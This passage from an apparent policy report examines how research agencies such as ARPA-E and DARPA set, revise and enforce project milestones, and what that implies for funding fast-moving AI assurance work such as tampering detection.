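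Performers also need to know what will count as success. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that an agency with a vague target can claim that good work fell short and keep the reward. Performers who expect this will put in less effort. A phrase such as "work to improve pandemic preparedness" is clear enough for funding research in an area, but not for judging whether a team has earned a payment. For that, the agency would have to specify, say, a vaccine at least 75 per cent effective against two named groups of virus. An option that depends on results needs similar precision.

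Agencies often decide whether to continue a project at a go/no-go review. A template from the Energy Department's renewable energy office (EERE, 2022) requires one at the end of each budget period, about every 12 to 18 months, with the criteria written into the plan of work. ARPA-E also reviews its projects every quarter. It asks performers for a written assessment of their progress, which can run to about 20 pages, and generally holds a meeting afterwards (ARPA-E, 2024). A three-year project could therefore produce 240 pages of assessments, and a programme director with 20 projects would have 80 reviews a year.

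An agency changes a project without ending it by amending the statement of work, the part of the agreement that lists the tasks. The DOE Alumni Network reports in *What Exactly Does "Rescoping" Mean?* that almost all Energy Department projects request and receive some kind of change. It is less clear how far the department can alter a project before it breaks the law under which it made the award. An agency that replaced image classifiers with chatbots halfway through a contract might face the same question. Stopping a project can also be slow and contentious. The network counted more than 300 terminated projects, many still waiting for the department to answer letters disputing the decision.

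Programme managers make or recommend most of these decisions. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes their freedom to design programmes, choose teams and change projects as the core of the "ARPA model". This freedom lets an agency move quickly, but it ties a programme to someone who will soon leave. An ARPA-E director has a standard term of three years and can spend the first 18 months designing a programme. The projects then run for two or three years, so the director who set the milestones has often left before the last ones fall due, and they have to be judged by a successor who also has a new programme to design.

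### What ARPA-E's records show

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff extended, cut and ended projects. Goldstein and Kearney had already analysed the agency's records as consultants to a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* has the most detailed figures.

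The data came from anonymised quarterly reports covering the agency's first six years. Goldstein and Kearney studied results only for the 234 projects that had finished by December 2015. The average award was $2.3 million, and planned lengths ranged from six months to four years.

At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and in 17 per cent this happened at least once a year. The share of projects whose milestones changed is probably higher, because the agency's database recorded only additions and deletions. It did not record a change if, for example, a director lowered a target but left the entry in place.

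ARPA-E projects were more likely to grow than to shrink, and on average they gained $0.2 million and half a year. The agency ended 25 projects early, usually because they had missed milestones. The National Academies report this as 6 per cent of 440 completed projects, but elsewhere they count only 234 projects as completed, which would make it 11 per cent.

Directors also rated each project every quarter. Green meant it was on track, yellow meant it had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed major milestones and might not recover. The table shows the next quarter's ratings.

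| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had a better rating three months later. This gives some support to ARPA-E's practice of letting directors decide, since ending every project after two consecutive red quarters would have stopped some that were about to recover. But the table overstates how well red projects did, because it leaves out those the agency ended before the next quarter.

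Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term research outputs than uncut projects that ended up about the same size. Staff may have correctly identified the weakest projects, or the cuts may have wasted half-finished work. The comparison can't separate these explanations because ARPA-E didn't cut projects at random.

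The researchers conclude that this kind of management can make public research more productive if the agency also takes risks when it selects projects. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of similar projects that ARPA-E did not manage this way. The National Academies add that the agency would have to record why it changed each milestone before anyone could tell whether the changes helped.

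The figures on staff turnover suggest that short terms for directors do little harm. Seventy per cent of projects changed director at least once, and these projects were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating. They were more likely to file a patent application, but this may be because projects that run longer have more time both to change directors and to file. The analysis allowed for a project's planned length but apparently not for extensions.

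The ratings have a more serious problem as a measure of success. The director could remove a milestone that a team was unlikely to reach, and the project could then finish green. A green rating may therefore reflect the director's leniency rather than the project's success.

Outside measures of ARPA-E's results are mixed. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) found that the agency's start-ups had a strong innovation advantage over comparison groups. They did better in business than applicants the agency had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups. These results reflect everything ARPA-E does, including how it picks companies, so they are weak evidence about milestones. The same few researchers produced most of this literature, and the four people who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* had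 all taken part in the National Academies' review.

For AI assurance, the main limitation of the ARPA-E figures is that nearly all the changes were to individual projects, and a battery team given another six months still has the same goal. The figures are good evidence that an agency can routinely adjust deadlines and targets, but not that it can replace the question a whole programme was set up to answer.

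### The thinner record at DARPA and IARPA

No comparable count of milestone changes seems to exist for DARPA or IARPA. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives. Those two had studied the Strategic Computing Initiative, an earlier effort to develop machine intelligence.

DARPA's management has varied with its directors. In the 1960s and 1990s the agency relied on broad announcements and on choosing the right people. George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, put more weight on milestones and go/no-go reviews. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's funding going to academic researchers fell by half. Strict reviews may have contributed, but he was also moving the agency towards applied military work, which would have favoured companies anyway.

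Auditors have mostly studied whether technology reaches use, rather than how milestones change. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how well DARPA did this in programmes completed since 2010. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a disagreement over a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a successful transition because it had gone on to further development, but the GAO did not because the project's funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition of a successful transition, so DARPA could use its own.

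A later audit, GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), covers the Pentagon office that oversees research and engineering. It found that the office was generally following its processes for managing such investments but called for better oversight. Neither audit shows how often DARPA changes a programme's goals or whether programmes that change do better.

### How far a four-year plan can fall behind

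The speed of AI progress gives a rough idea of how much a fixed plan has to withstand. METR, whose measurements Dalrymple cited when he explained ARIA's decision, estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 207 days. Four years is 1,461 days, so the growth over a four-year programme would be

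2^(1,461/207) ≈ 2^7.06 ≈ 133

Suppose the best models could do 15-minute tasks when an agency wrote its targets for a four-year programme. If the length of task they could do doubled about seven times over those four years, they could do tasks of about 33 hours by the end. If it doubled every four months, there would be 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold increase, and they could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

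The table gives the growth between one chance to change the goals and the next.

| Time between chances | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 6.3 times | 23 times |
| 48 months | 133 times | 4,096 times |

An agency can't solve this by aiming further ahead. If it assumed the slower rate and the faster one turned out to be right, its forecast for the fourth year would be too low by a factor of about 31. METR calls its recent values uncertain, and an official writing a solicitation in 2019 had no such estimate.

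These figures measure capability, not the difficulty of assurance. The 1.5-metre limit for a taxiing aircraft hasn't changed. A model that works for 33 hours gives a tester many more steps to check than one that works for 15 minutes, but nobody has shown that checking it is 133 times harder. More capable models can make some assurance work easier, as ARIA expects with proofs.

More frequent decisions reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a major change is equally likely to come in any month, an agency with 18-month phases will wait nine months on average for its next scheduled decision. If the change comes during the last phase, no scheduled decision remains before the programme ends. GARD had this problem, because its original plan put the last decision on whether to continue around month 30, and ChatGPT came out in month 36.

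### The case for fixed milestones, and the case against

The first reason to keep milestones fixed is accountability. In 2025, the GAO criticised the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US armed forces adopt commercial technology, for having no performance goals or measures for its current strategy. This limited the unit's ability to gauge its progress towards meeting the Pentagon's most critical needs. A research agency that can rewrite any target at any time has similar difficulty judging its progress, and so do its funders.

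Fixed tests also let an agency compare results over time, an ability TrojAI largely lost by changing its models and triggers in every round. They also make it harder for an agency to adjust its goal to fit its results. The dispute over the barnacle project is a mild example of such an adjustment, since DARPA's definition of success counted a project without funding as a success.

Agencies can also stop work quietly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes DARPA's past support for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. A director who thought it a "damn fool" project ended it before Congress could look into it. He was probably right to end it, but avoiding scrutiny makes it harder to learn from the mistake.

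A fixed number can be very useful if it measures the right thing. In 2010 ARPA-E started an electricity storage programme and required applicants to show a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues write that this later became the industry's benchmark. The target didn't depend on any particular kind of battery, and buyers would want cheap storage whichever design won. GARD's most demanding targets, by contrast, depended on how badly rival defences performed.

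The main argument against fixed milestones is that an agency often doesn't know enough to choose good ones. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a 2007 law that required American fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of biofuel. Ethanol from maize met its schedule through 2022, because producers already knew how to make it. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that the government repeatedly had to lower the required amounts. Assurance for language models is closer to the case of ethanol from fibrous plants, since researchers are still working out what to measure.

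There is also some evidence that scientists do better when they can change direction. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a charity that funds people instead of projects. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study in which its researchers published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health to pursue aims set in advance. The National Academies mention research suggesting that strict rules for ending projects suit small improvements to known technology, while exploring new technology requires patience and tolerance of failure.

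This evidence doesn't transfer easily to assurance. High-impact papers are a reasonable measure of success in biology research, but a certifier needs evidence about a particular system, and a research team free to choose its own direction may prefer a more interesting problem. Azoulay and colleagues themselves argue that the ARPA model needs quantifiable goals and ways to track progress, and they doubt that it suits an aim as broad as "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". Without something to measure, a programme manager has little basis for stopping one project and expanding another.

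An agency that changes its milestones could keep much of the protection that fixed ones provide by publishing the old target, the new one, the date and the reason. ARPA-E's database lacked a reason for each change and often did not show that a target had changed. Ammann's new thesis for Safeguarded AI comes closer to such a record.

### Three ways of writing the goal

Suppose an agency starts a four-year programme to detect tampering in the AI systems that the government buys. At the start these are mostly image classifiers, but in the third year the government begins buying chatbots. The agency could have written its goal in any of these ways:

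| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| A number on a named type of model | By the end of year four, detect 95 per cent of tampered image classifiers and wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of clean ones |
| A standing question with renewable tests | Can a buyer detect tampering in the models that the government is now buying? New test models every six months |
| Money in stages | $2 million for the first year, and $2 million for each further year only if the detectors beat a simple method that the agency names in advance |

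The numerical target gives the clearest result, because everyone can see at the end whether the teams reached 95 per cent. Companies that still use image classifiers can rely on the answer. But the target gives the teams no reason to look at chatbots, and the agency would need to amend their contracts to make them do so. Clancy and colleagues call such a goal solution-targeting, because the agency specifies a successful result and leaves the method to the teams.

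Solution-targeting works best when an outsider can easily confirm the result. NASA used it to develop cargo flights to the International Space Station, paying companies fixed prices for completing set milestones, which helped SpaceX enter the business. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for new reactor technology, proposes similar payments for reactor projects, with milestones that include a completed design, a licence application and the regulator's approval. Assurance research has fewer milestones like these. Certification of a self-steering aircraft would be one, but no regulator certifies that a chatbot has no hidden triggers.

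A standing question is much easier to adapt, because testers can include chatbots in the next round without changing the goal. In Clancy and colleagues' terms this is problem-targeting, because the agency funds work in an area without defining the final result. This approach requires testers who can build new tests quickly, but TrojAI's were usually more than a year behind the field. It also makes the final score hard to interpret unless testers keep some of the original image classifiers in every round.

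Staged funding limits the loss, but it doesn't determine what the work should be about. If the detectors fail the test at the end of the third year, the agency saves the last $2 million but still has no answer about chatbots. To get one, it needs a new solicitation, with the delays that BENGAL and AIQ went through. The detectors might also keep beating the simple method on image classifiers, and the agency would then go on paying for work on models it had stopped buying. Continued funding should therefore depend on whether the problem still matters as well as whether the teams are making progress.

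An agency can combine these approaches, for instance by attaching staged payments to a standing question and setting a new numerical target for each stage. The stages help only if the agency is prepared to stop the work. ARPA-E's directors have a legal duty to recommend ending projects when necessary, and they review each one every quarter, yet the agency ended at most about one in nine early. A programme manager who designed a programme and chose its teams has obvious reasons to continue it. Dalrymple did stop a strand of his own programme, but it did not yet have a team.
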